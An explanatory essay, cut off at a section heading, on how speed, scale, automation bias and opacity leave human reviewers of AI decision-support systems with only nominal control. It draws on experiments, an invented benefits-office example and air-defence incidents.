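# What erodes human agency in decisions made with AI: speed, scale, bias and the black-box problem

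## What human agency means in a decision made with AI

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or predicts and leaves the final decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspicious scans, banks to rank loan applicants, and armed forces to propose targets. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and has the formal authority to accept or reject it. Organisations often present the operator as the safeguard, since the operator can still reject the software's mistakes.

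The safeguard can fail even when the operator keeps their authority. Researchers who study human–AI partnerships name four main drivers of this failure, meaning features of the system, the work or the operator that reduce human agency. Recommendations may take effect too fast to check (speed) or be too numerous for a person to review (scale). People may systematically favour or discount machine advice (bias). The operator may also be unable to find out why the system gave a particular output or when it is likely to fail (opacity, or the black-box problem).

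"Agency" has many meanings, so judging whether people have it in a real workplace requires a specific definition. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), an AutoPractices Project toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark produced with 49 contributors from many disciplines, offers a workable one with three parts. First, the operator must be able to understand the system and reasonably foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in the setting at hand. Second, they must be able to deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time. Third, they must be able to act in a way that makes a difference to how the system is used. The same conditions apply outside the military, for example to a radiologist or a caseworker.

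The definition joins its parts with "and", so on a strict reading an operator who lacks any one of them has no agency. Elsewhere the AutoPractices Project describes agency as higher or lower in quality, which suits practice better because most operators understand a system only in part.

The four drivers weaken agency in different ways. Opacity weakens understanding and foresight. An operator who cannot tell when the system is likely to fail has no reason to check one recommendation more closely than another. Speed reduces the time for deliberation, and it also removes the power to act once a recommendation has taken effect and cannot be reversed. Scale weakens deliberation too, even when there is plenty of time for each case, because the operator's attention runs out over the day. Bias is harder to see from outside, because a biased operator can have the time, the information and a working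 "reject" button and still weigh the machine's advice badly.

### Nominal control

Bode (2026), the political scientist who leads the AutoPractices project, described "nominal human control" at a meeting on military AI in Geneva. Under nominal control, people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them. Her example was military decision-support systems, whose operators have the final say over targets. Bode argued that neither having the final say nor being present at the moment of use guarantees that operators exercise any judgement.

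Formal authority comes from rules, such as a statute, a job description or a login with the right permissions. Agency depends on what the operator can do on an ordinary working day, so an audit that reads only the rules will not detect when agency is missing. The definition of agency also covers slightly more than the list in Bode's account of nominal control, because it requires that the operator's decision can affect the outcome. An operator with time, information and a clear head may deliberate well and press "reject", yet change nothing because the rejection goes into a queue that nobody opens until the payment has stopped.

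Feeling in control is also a poor guide to agency. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person can share a picture of the task with a system that plans and carries out many steps on its own, yet have lost substantive oversight of the system. The argument is theoretical and the paper offers no experiment to support it, but the same loss could plausibly occur with many other kinds of system. Someone who clicks "approve" all day feels that they are deciding all day, so asking operators whether they feel in charge reveals little about whether they are. An organisation can learn more by planting known errors among the real recommendations and checking whether the outcome changes when the recommendation is wrong.

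The person whom a decision concerns can lose agency too, not only the operator. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on human oversight centres on the judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter who uses the system and neglects the person affected. On this view, human agency also depends on whether that person can understand, question and reshape the decision. A caseworker may study a file with care and reject bad advice, yet the claimant may still receive a refusal with no reasons and no usable appeal. Ji worries more about life choices such as a career, where a system's rankings can make one future look sensible and push others out of view. A person may then feel no pressure and experience the choice as their own, even as their ability to form and revise their own aims weakens. Ji adds that the harm is worst for people with little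 money, few trusted advisers and no margin for a mistake. Many applicants for public benefits fit that description.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office employs four reviewers, who together have 1,440 minutes a day to review files. The example is invented, with figures chosen to keep the sums easy. For each file, somebody must decide whether to grant or refuse a claim. A proper check, in which a reviewer opens the file and compares the documents with the proposed decision, takes 12 minutes. At 100 files a day, the team can check every file properly and have four hours left in total.

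The office then buys a model that recommends a decision on every file, and the load rises to 600 files a day. The model gets 8% of them wrong, or 48 a day. A recommendation takes effect after five minutes unless a reviewer stops it. A reviewer who checks a file properly catches an error 75% of the time. The office still has four reviewers working the same hours, and any of them may still reject any recommendation.

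Whether reviewers should reject more recommendations depends on which ones they reject. A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct decision | Wrongful override |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

Missed errors are the mark of automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice that is wrong or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Wrongful overrides are the mark of algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is right. Two rates summarise how a team of reviewers behaves. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. The wrongful override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct recommendations that the operator rejects. If *a*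 is the model's own accuracy, then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The first term represents the good advice that survives review, and the second represents the bad advice that review stops. Without review, the model would score *a*, so reviewers improve the result only when the errors they catch, (1 − *a*)*h*, outnumber the good recommendations they overturn, *af*.

With *a* = 0.92 and *h* = 0.75, that happens only while *f* stays below about 6.5%. If the office could properly check all 600 files, its reviewers would catch 36 of the 48 errors. But the other 552 recommendations are right, and wrongly overriding 36 of them would cancel the gain. Because right recommendations are 11.5 times as common as wrong ones, reviewers must be more than 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one for their overrides to improve accuracy. This ratio rises with the model's accuracy,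 reaching 99 for a model that is 99% accurate.

The agreement rate, the share of recommendations that operators accept, is therefore not enough by itself to establish whether they exercised agency. Four teams of reviewers working with the same 92% model illustrate this.

| How the reviewers behave | Agreement rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 92% |
| Catch 75% of errors, spoil no good advice | 94% | 98% |
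| Reject 6% of files at random | 94% | 87% |
| Catch 75% of errors, reject 10% of good advice | 85% | 89% |

The second and third teams would look identical on a manager's dashboard. The fourth team looks the most independent but does worse than the model would alone.

The formula has limits. It counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, which a claimant would dispute. It also assumes only two possible decisions, so rejecting a wrong answer always yields the right one. When there are more than two, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with several categories, a team may also settle on one that neither the person nor the machine proposed.

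### Deferring to a better adviser

If following the model often leads to accurate decisions, it matters whether a person who follows it is still exercising judgement. Philosophers have debated the same question about people who defer to human experts, mostly without machines in mind.

Much of the argument starts from Joseph Raz's work on political and legal authority. Raz imagined someone who knows that an authority errs less than they do, but who only gives its view some extra weight before deciding. When the extra weight changes the decision, the person's errors fall to the authority's rate. When they still contradict the authority, they keep their own, higher rate of error. So the person does best to let the authority's verdict replace their own. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the passage as the Track Record Argument and describes an experiment that its defenders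 cite. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always choose the more common option and are right in 75% of trials. People predict green about 75% of the time and, if their guesses have no link to the actual sequence, are right in 62.5%. The formula above gives the same figure for an operator who rejects a quarter of the advice of a 75% accurate model at random.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a theory of belief that borrows Raz's structure. She argues against the modern idea that a self-governing thinker should rely on nobody else. Her argument begins with self-trust. Nobody can show that their own perception, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so a reflective person has to trust them. Other people have the same kind of faculties, so to be consistent, a reflective person must also place some trust in other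 people. Some of them will be more likely to get at the truth in a given field, and for these people she proposes the pre-emption thesis: the fact that the authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that replaces my other reasons rather than simply adding to them.

On Zagzebski's account, a person who defers to an authority still has their other reasons in mind but does not weigh them, much as a driver at a red light does not weigh the law against the wish to get home. Deferring is justified by the believer's own conscientious judgement that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out alone. Zagzebski therefore holds that self-governance requires such deference. She allows that inanimate things such as satellite navigation can be authorities in this sense, but without the trust between persons that gives authority its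 full strength.

Lackey thinks the theory permits too much deference. A member of a white supremacist group may sincerely judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she could work out alone, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Her deference is then rational under the theory. In Lackey's other case, a pastor whom a believer regards as a moral authority announces that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all her evidence, the believer has no grounds left for rejecting it. Lackey would have us treat the expert as an adviser whose testimony we weigh with our other evidence. Zagzebski does leave some room for dissent. In Zagzebski's example, a church member may conclude on reflection that the church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching, although reaching such conclusions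 often would weaken her belief in the church's authority generally.

Other critics challenge the track-record argument itself. Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but notes that a believer can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, whereas an investor told to buy or sell has only two options. A layman who suspends judgement when he disagrees with an expert gives up the best result but avoids the worst. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also recommend suspending judgement, and that following the authority then still gives the better record. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) considers the case in which expert and layman already agree. A layman with good reasons of his own for a belief would have to stop relying on them upon learning that an expert shares it, which looks like a step backwards. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in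 which Zagzebski first set out the theory, Baril argues that understanding also has value. For some people, working out moral and religious beliefs for themselves may be part of living well, even if those beliefs are somewhat less accurate as a result.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the dispute to AI and argues that the objections are stronger there. Many AI systems lack the signs of trouble that a human expert can show, such as hesitation, self-contradiction or reasons that a colleague can pick apart. Users may also assume that such a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. Lange proposes instead that users treat the output as one weighty reason among others. They would defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring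 error, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they hold independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The two camps disagree less about accuracy than they seem to. Raz explicitly assumes that no other relevant information is available. A reviewer with no other information can't tell good advice from bad, so they reject both at the same rate and should stop rejecting advice. Lange's fourth condition covers a reviewer who does have other information, such as a payslip that never reached the model.

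The critics have the stronger argument where the operator's job is to check the model. A reviewer who replaces her own judgement with the model's verdict on every file catches none of its errors. But Zagzebski's point still holds for whole classes of files. A reviewer can look at the model's record, conclude that it does better than she does on routine renewals, and follow it there without checking each one. This is a judgement she can revise. It requires her to know something about the system, to have had time to form a view, and to be able to stop deferring when the record changes. These are the same three parts of agency, applied to a class of files instead of a single one. A colleague who follows the model because the five minutes ran out has the same agreement rate, but she hasn't judged whether the model should be followed.

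### What experiments on human–AI teams have found

Whether people tell good advice from bad well enough to help is an empirical question. The standard reference is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effects, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the sample consists almost entirely of operators in the sense used here.

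Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the human-AI combinations scored higher than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but lower than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). When the person was the stronger of the two, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird images, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%.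 The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. By the formula, people choosing between "fake" and "genuine" with a 73% accurate adviser improve on its accuracy only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, which they evidently were not on the hotel reviews.

If the benefits office's reviewers would be less than 92% accurate on their own, the office resembles the studies in which adding a person lowered performance. But it is also fair to compare the combination with people alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues note matters wherever law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. By that comparison, the evidence for combining people and AI is strong. The studies also measure only what the experimenters chose to score, usually accuracy, error or quality. A negative *g* shows that people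 spoiled good advice or failed to add enough, but not whether they had the time, information and power that agency requires.

The headline figure warrants caution because the effects varied enormously from study to study, and most of that variation remains unexplained. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted. That might have meant that newer systems or better designs were closing the gap.

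Later evidence does not support the hopeful reading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only the 171 effects from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The only human check was the authors' own, of 30 papers at each stage, so the data may still contain errors. Because only peer-reviewed experiments qualified, the systems tested will also tend to be older than those now in use. Still, the results point in the same direction as the earlier ones, although the two analyses share almost no studies.

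Both analyses hint that people and AI might do better if they divided the task between them. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each produce a complete answer and the person then chooses. Only three experiments in the 2024 sample assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 sample, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results than both baselines, but they treat this as an idea to test in new experiments because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

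Another option is to help the operator see which recommendations to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. When confidence separated them better, the person and the AI together outscored what either did alone more often and by a larger margin. In the formula's terms, a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones well can raise the catch rate without raising wrongful overrides. This may also explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying an AI's confidence, because the display can help an operator choose what to doubt only if the confidence is lower when the advice is wrong.

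## Speed: too little time to check

An operator loses agency to speed when a recommendation takes effect before they can read it, check it and act on the result. In the benefits office, a reviewer needs 12 minutes to check a file but has only five, and this would be true even if the office received a single file a day. Hiring more reviewers can help only if several of them can share one check. Three reviewers who split a file evenly would need four minutes, which leaves one minute to tell each other what they found.

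Before switching a system on, an organisation can time a proper check and compare that with the time the system's settings allow. The slow files matter more than the average one. If a typical check takes 12 minutes, checking the file of a claimant with three employers may take half an hour, and the model is probably wrong more often about claimants like her. Reviewers also need time to catch up. A driver who takes back control from a partly automated car has to look at the road and work out what the other cars are doing before steering can help. Similarly, if the window is five minutes and a reviewer opens the file after four, one minute is left for both understanding the case and checking it.

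In five minutes, a reviewer can still do a simple check, such as comparing one payslip with the income on the form. She will catch errors that a single document reveals but miss those that appear only when she compares several. Shortening the review therefore usually lowers the share of errors she catches gradually, and that share reaches zero only when she has no time to look at anything.

### Who sets the window, and what silence means

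Some limits on the time for a check come from an opponent or an event, such as an incoming missile. Others come from the organisation, which may have promised claimants a same-day decision, or from a software default that nobody has looked at since installation. A ship's crew cannot slow a missile down, but the benefits office could decide tomorrow to allow a day instead of five minutes. It is therefore worth asking who set the limit when a manager says there is no time for a check.

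It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. Air defence systems, which detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles, generally offer two modes, as Bode and Watts explain in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 such systems. In manual mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises a launch. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless the operator aborts in time.

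Suppose that nobody in the benefits office reviews any recommendations for a day. If unreviewed recommendations take effect automatically, all 48 wrong ones go through. If they wait for approval, the office stops the 48 errors but also delays 552 correct decisions, including some payments that people need. Under either rule, nobody has judged the cases, but the second makes the failure visible because a backlog builds up, while automatic approvals look like finished work. The second rule protects only against an absent reviewer, though, because a hurried one can still click "approve" 600 times.

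### What people do when time is short

Experimental evidence suggests that people rely heavily on AI whether or not they are in a hurry, and that hurrying takes away their ability to correct it.

The fullest test is a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). It uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. In offloading, by contrast, a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants each answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Every question has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten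 cents, but it costs five.

Participants with access to AI had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each question and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short justification.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly, while those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

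The 79.8% figure overstates how much thinking the chatbot displaced. More than half of people's unaided answers were wrong, and the questions are designed to invite one particular mistake. Some people who accepted that mistake from the chatbot would have made it alone. Others may have read the justification carefully and found it convincing. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

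The second experiment added time pressure by giving 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question, while the rest had no limit. In the third, which had no time limit, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. The results for people who consulted the chatbot, converted to catch rates and wrongful override rates, are as follows.

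| Experiment and group | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| First: no time limit | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Second: no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Second: 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Third: no rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third: rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

The 30-second limit made people less accurate, but it did not make them follow wrong answers more often. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% on questions without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on questions with it available. People under the limit rejected right answers at least as often as wrong ones, so their rejections no longer helped. Some of this may reflect people running out of time, since Shaw and Nave scored timeouts as incorrect. The limit's effect on how well people told right advice from wrong was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10).

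A pooled analysis of all three experiments examines cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under the time limit, the share of these cases in which people rejected its answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected its answer but still got the question wrong rose by about eight points, to 13.8%. By subtraction, the share in which they followed the chatbot rose by about four points, although it fell by two in the second experiment's own figures. The drop in correct overrides is much clearer than this change in following, which is too small and inconsistent to support the idea that hurry makes people surrender.

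*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports a similar pattern. When the advice came first, time pressure cut the average time per decision from 48 to 39 seconds. The rate of overreliance went from 0.51 to 0.56, which is not a clear change given the standard error of 0.05 on each figure. When people saw the advice seems to have mattered more. Under time pressure, those who saw it at the start were quicker than those who saw it afterwards, but overrelied on it more often. Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the recommendation may therefore reduce overreliance, but it takes up some of their already limited time.

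Following the machine in a hurry can also be sensible. In the second experiment, people who regularly used the chatbot scored 71.3% under the time limit when it was right, compared with 32.6% for people who answered without it under the same limit. When the chatbot was wrong, the regular users scored 12.1%. The result then depends on the chatbot's answer, and the person's own judgment adds little.

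Rewards and feedback improved both rates, so people did not merely become more suspicious. But Shaw and Nave tested the two measures only together, so we can't tell which one caused the improvement, and they did not test them under a time limit. Feedback is also much harder to provide in a benefits office, where a wrong refusal may come to light months later or never. Files seeded with errors could provide some feedback, because the office knows the right answers in advance.

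Even the best group in the table was only 5.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, short of the 11.5 that the office's reviewers need. If the reviewers rejected advice at that group's rates, team accuracy would be about 88%. The reviewers might do better, since people may overrule an adviser less often when they have learned that it is usually right than when it is wrong half the time. The experiments also used puzzles built to mislead, in a single session with little at stake. They are good evidence that people often fail to check even with unlimited time, but weaker evidence of how often a trained caseworker would fail to check.

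### Air defence and judgement moved earlier

For decades, air defence crews have had very little time to make decisions. Bode and Watts found that five short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The figures come from open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts treat them as indicative. But even if the real times were twice as long, nobody could reliably identify an aircraft, consider the alternatives and call off an attack in 12 seconds.

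People therefore make the important judgements earlier, when they decide what the system will treat as a threat and when to put it in automatic mode. The American Patriot system classifies objects by features such as their flight profile and point of origin. Its designers must define a missile broadly enough to include one that flies a little slower than expected or arrives from an unusual angle, but narrowly enough to exclude friendly aircraft.

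In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, in two of the system's 11 engagements. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its criteria for that class were based on the many such missiles in use worldwide, though they could have been based on the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. British investigators listed other causes, including the aircraft's own identification equipment. Still, whoever set the criteria had made much of the decision before the Patriot crew saw anything, and the crew had neither the time nor the information to overrule it.

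A second approval does not help if it arrives too late. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian officials said the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. The rules required someone else to confirm the target. The operator tried to get authorisation from a superior, could not get through, and fired.

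A few minutes are often too little time to check a decision, but they can be enough. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing 290 people. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's own display showed it climbing, and the senior officers who could have checked did not. Having only four minutes made an error more likely, but another American ship, the *Sides*, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

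### Buying time

An organisation that controls the window can impose a hold, so that no recommendation takes effect until there has been time for a proper check. If the benefits office extends the window from five minutes to one day, a 12-minute check fits easily. But every claimant then waits longer, including the 92% whose recommendation was right.

A hold also gives people time without making them use it. In the second Wharton experiment, people with no time limit still followed about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers. Some evidence suggests that waiting can help. Shaw and Nave cite a 2024 study by Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin, which found that a forced delay increased deliberation on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But a reviewer who already has a recommendation on the screen and other files waiting may use the delay for something else.

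Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would add friction more selectively. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and produce material faster than their users can meaningfully review it. They recommend that the agent stop for explicit verification before any consequential action, and that users record their own view before they see the agent's. They also advise organisations to watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. This is a position paper, and they test none of these claims. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a hold that annoys reviewers may not last long.

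Holding only irreversible actions is the better choice for most offices. The benefits office could let renewals through at once and hold every recommendation to refuse a claim or stop a payment, because a family that misses the rent may lose its home before anyone corrects the mistake. This limits the delay to the cases where an error does most harm (whether four reviewers can get through those cases is a matter of scale). The weakness is that somebody has to sort the actions correctly. An overpayment may seem reversible because the law allows the office to reclaim it, but a claimant who has already spent the money may be unable to repay it, and may then face a debt she could not have foreseen.

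Delay can also lose lives or money. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* watched an Iraqi fighter for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The fighter hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave its commanders more latitude to fire first, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those looser rules a year later. After the 2003 incidents, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from air force controllers before firing. According to John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to request authorisation and get an answer.

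So a hold is a poor remedy when an opponent determines how much time there is, and the alternative is to rely on judgements made in advance. People disagree about whether that is enough. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control. They operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and can be overridden by an operator. Bode and Watts argue that control depends on whether the operator understands the situation and can scrutinise the system's choice at the moment of use, and that good decisions made earlier cannot replace this. They also see something circular in the appeal to speed, since armed forces automate because people are too slow and then rely on those same people to supervise the result.

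The Campaign is right that people can exercise real agency by making judgements early. A person who sets the criteria for a missile battery, or decides which renewals a model may approve unaided, can have the time, knowledge and power to change the outcome. But she exercises that agency only over situations she could foresee. Foresight is also not enough if nobody acts on it. Many training exercises before 2003 had shown that the Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe, and the army had not fixed the problem.

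This makes the power to suspend automatic operation especially important. Crews have to switch an air defence system into automatic mode, and they can switch it back. A crew member with six seconds cannot judge a target, but may have had an hour to notice airliners taking off nearby. But leaving automatic mode is risky if a missile does come. In the benefits office, a reviewer could stop automatic approval of housing claims on the day the housing rules change. The reviewer can take a morning to decide this, before the five-minute limit on the first claim starts.

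## Scale: more recommendations than a person can review

Even if the benefits office allows a day for each recommendation, its four reviewers cannot complete 600 checks of 12 minutes each in a working day. An operator loses agency to scale when they have time to review any one case but not all of them. Hiring sixteen more reviewers would solve this problem, but it would not help if the time allowed for each case were too short.

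A simple ratio shows how large the problem is:

utilisation = recommendations per day × minutes per check ÷ reviewer minutes available per day

The office's ratio of review work to available time is 600 × 12 ÷ 1,440 = 5, so the reviewers can properly check only 120 of the 600 files. If they pick those at random, about ten will contain wrong recommendations, and the reviewers will catch about seven. The other 41 of the day's 48 errors take effect.

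Before it buys a system, an organisation can calculate its reviewers' utilisation, which is the checking time needed divided by the time available. The available time should exclude meetings, phone calls and appeals, which managers tend to forget. Even when utilisation is just below 1, files can wait a long time because they arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, which has one reviewer, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a check, where *u* is the utilisation. If checks average 12 minutes, the average wait is 48 minutes at 80% utilisation and almost four hours at 95%. Waits are shorter when four reviewers share a queue, but they still rise steeply as utilisation approaches 1.

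### What happens to the excess

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when people must review every action of a software agent in equal depth, output can grow until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams relax the review requirements. An overloaded benefits office cannot let its queue stall for long, because claimants need the money, so it has to shorten its checks, review only a sample, or approve files unread.

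Checking every file would leave 2.4 minutes for each. These quick checks would need to catch only 15% of errors to match the random sample, which seems achievable. But they would miss the same kinds of error every day. If the error in a claimant's case takes ten minutes to spot, a quick check would have no chance of catching it, whereas a random sample would give her a one-in-five chance of a proper check.

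The office can also use sampling to estimate how often the model is wrong. In a five-day week, the reviewers would check 600 files and find errors in about 6% of them. The true rate is 8%, but the reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, so the office has to adjust for this. The estimate is only sound if the sample is random. Reviewers who choose files that look easy or are at the top of the list learn little about the rest.

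Approving files unread catches no errors and leaves the most misleading record, because the log will list 600 human decisions, each with a name and a time. An office that openly automated 480 decisions and checked 120 would protect claimants better than one whose reviewers clicked "approve" on all 600, although the second would appear to have more human oversight.

### Why people miss rare errors

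The figures so far are based on a proper check catching 75% of errors, but that share probably changes with how many files the reviewer has already read and how rarely the model is wrong.

During the Second World War, after British radar operators had missed signals on long patrols, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how attention declines over a long watch. In the experiment reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in one small step per second. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and were missing 28% by the end of the two-hour watch, so most of the decline came within the first hour. A caseworker's files are more varied than a clock face, so her attention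 may last longer, but reviewing 600 nearly identical screens with an "approve" button is fairly close to Mackworth's task.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists, who read the same set of mammograms in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers when the mammograms were mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a session where half the cases were cancers.

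This behaviour is partly reasonable. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. In the terms of the benefits office example, both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate fall. If the model is very accurate, overriding it less often may well improve overall accuracy. But missing a weapon is worse than opening a suitcase needlessly, and wrongly refusing someone may be worse than taking an extra look at a valid refusal.

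Improving the model therefore makes its remaining errors harder for people to catch. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who checks 30 files a day would meet a wrong recommendation about once every three days. Seeding errors can counter this by making them less rare, as airports do when they project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. But each seeded file takes 12 minutes of the reviewers' time, and the office is already short of that time.

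### One model at every desk

Before the office bought its model, reviewers made different mistakes. One might have been too strict about missing payslips, while another misread the rules on lodgers. A single model makes the same mistake in every file where the issue comes up.

Suppose 100 offices have to apply a new housing rule. If each relies on its own expert, and each expert has an 8% chance of misreading the rule, about eight offices will get it wrong. If all 100 rely on one model with the same 8% chance, most likely none will get it wrong, but there is an 8% chance that they all will. The expected number of offices in error is eight in both cases, but a nationwide failure is far more likely with the shared model.

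The same applies to amounts of money. When many caseworkers estimate incomes, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* errors has variance

σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The average of 100 independent estimates has a variance of 1% of σ², where σ² is the variance of each estimate. If the correlation between estimates is only 0.2, the variance of the average is about 21% of σ², and adding more estimates can't bring it below 20%.

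Second opinions lose value for the same reason. Two independent reviewers who each miss a quarter of the errors will both miss only about 6%. If they both work from the same model's summary of the file, they may miss the same quarter. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 20.9% of their specific criticisms, against 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would, though it doesn't measure shared mistakes, since many of the criticisms were correct.

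A single correction can repair every instance of a repeated error, and such errors are easy to detect in principle. If the model wrongly refuses 30 lodgers a day, reviewers who check a random fifth of the files will almost certainly catch at least one on the first day. But they will catch four or five between them, so each reviewer will see about one and may well take it for an isolated mistake. To find the pattern, somebody has to collect the rejections and compare them.

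### Code review after output doubled

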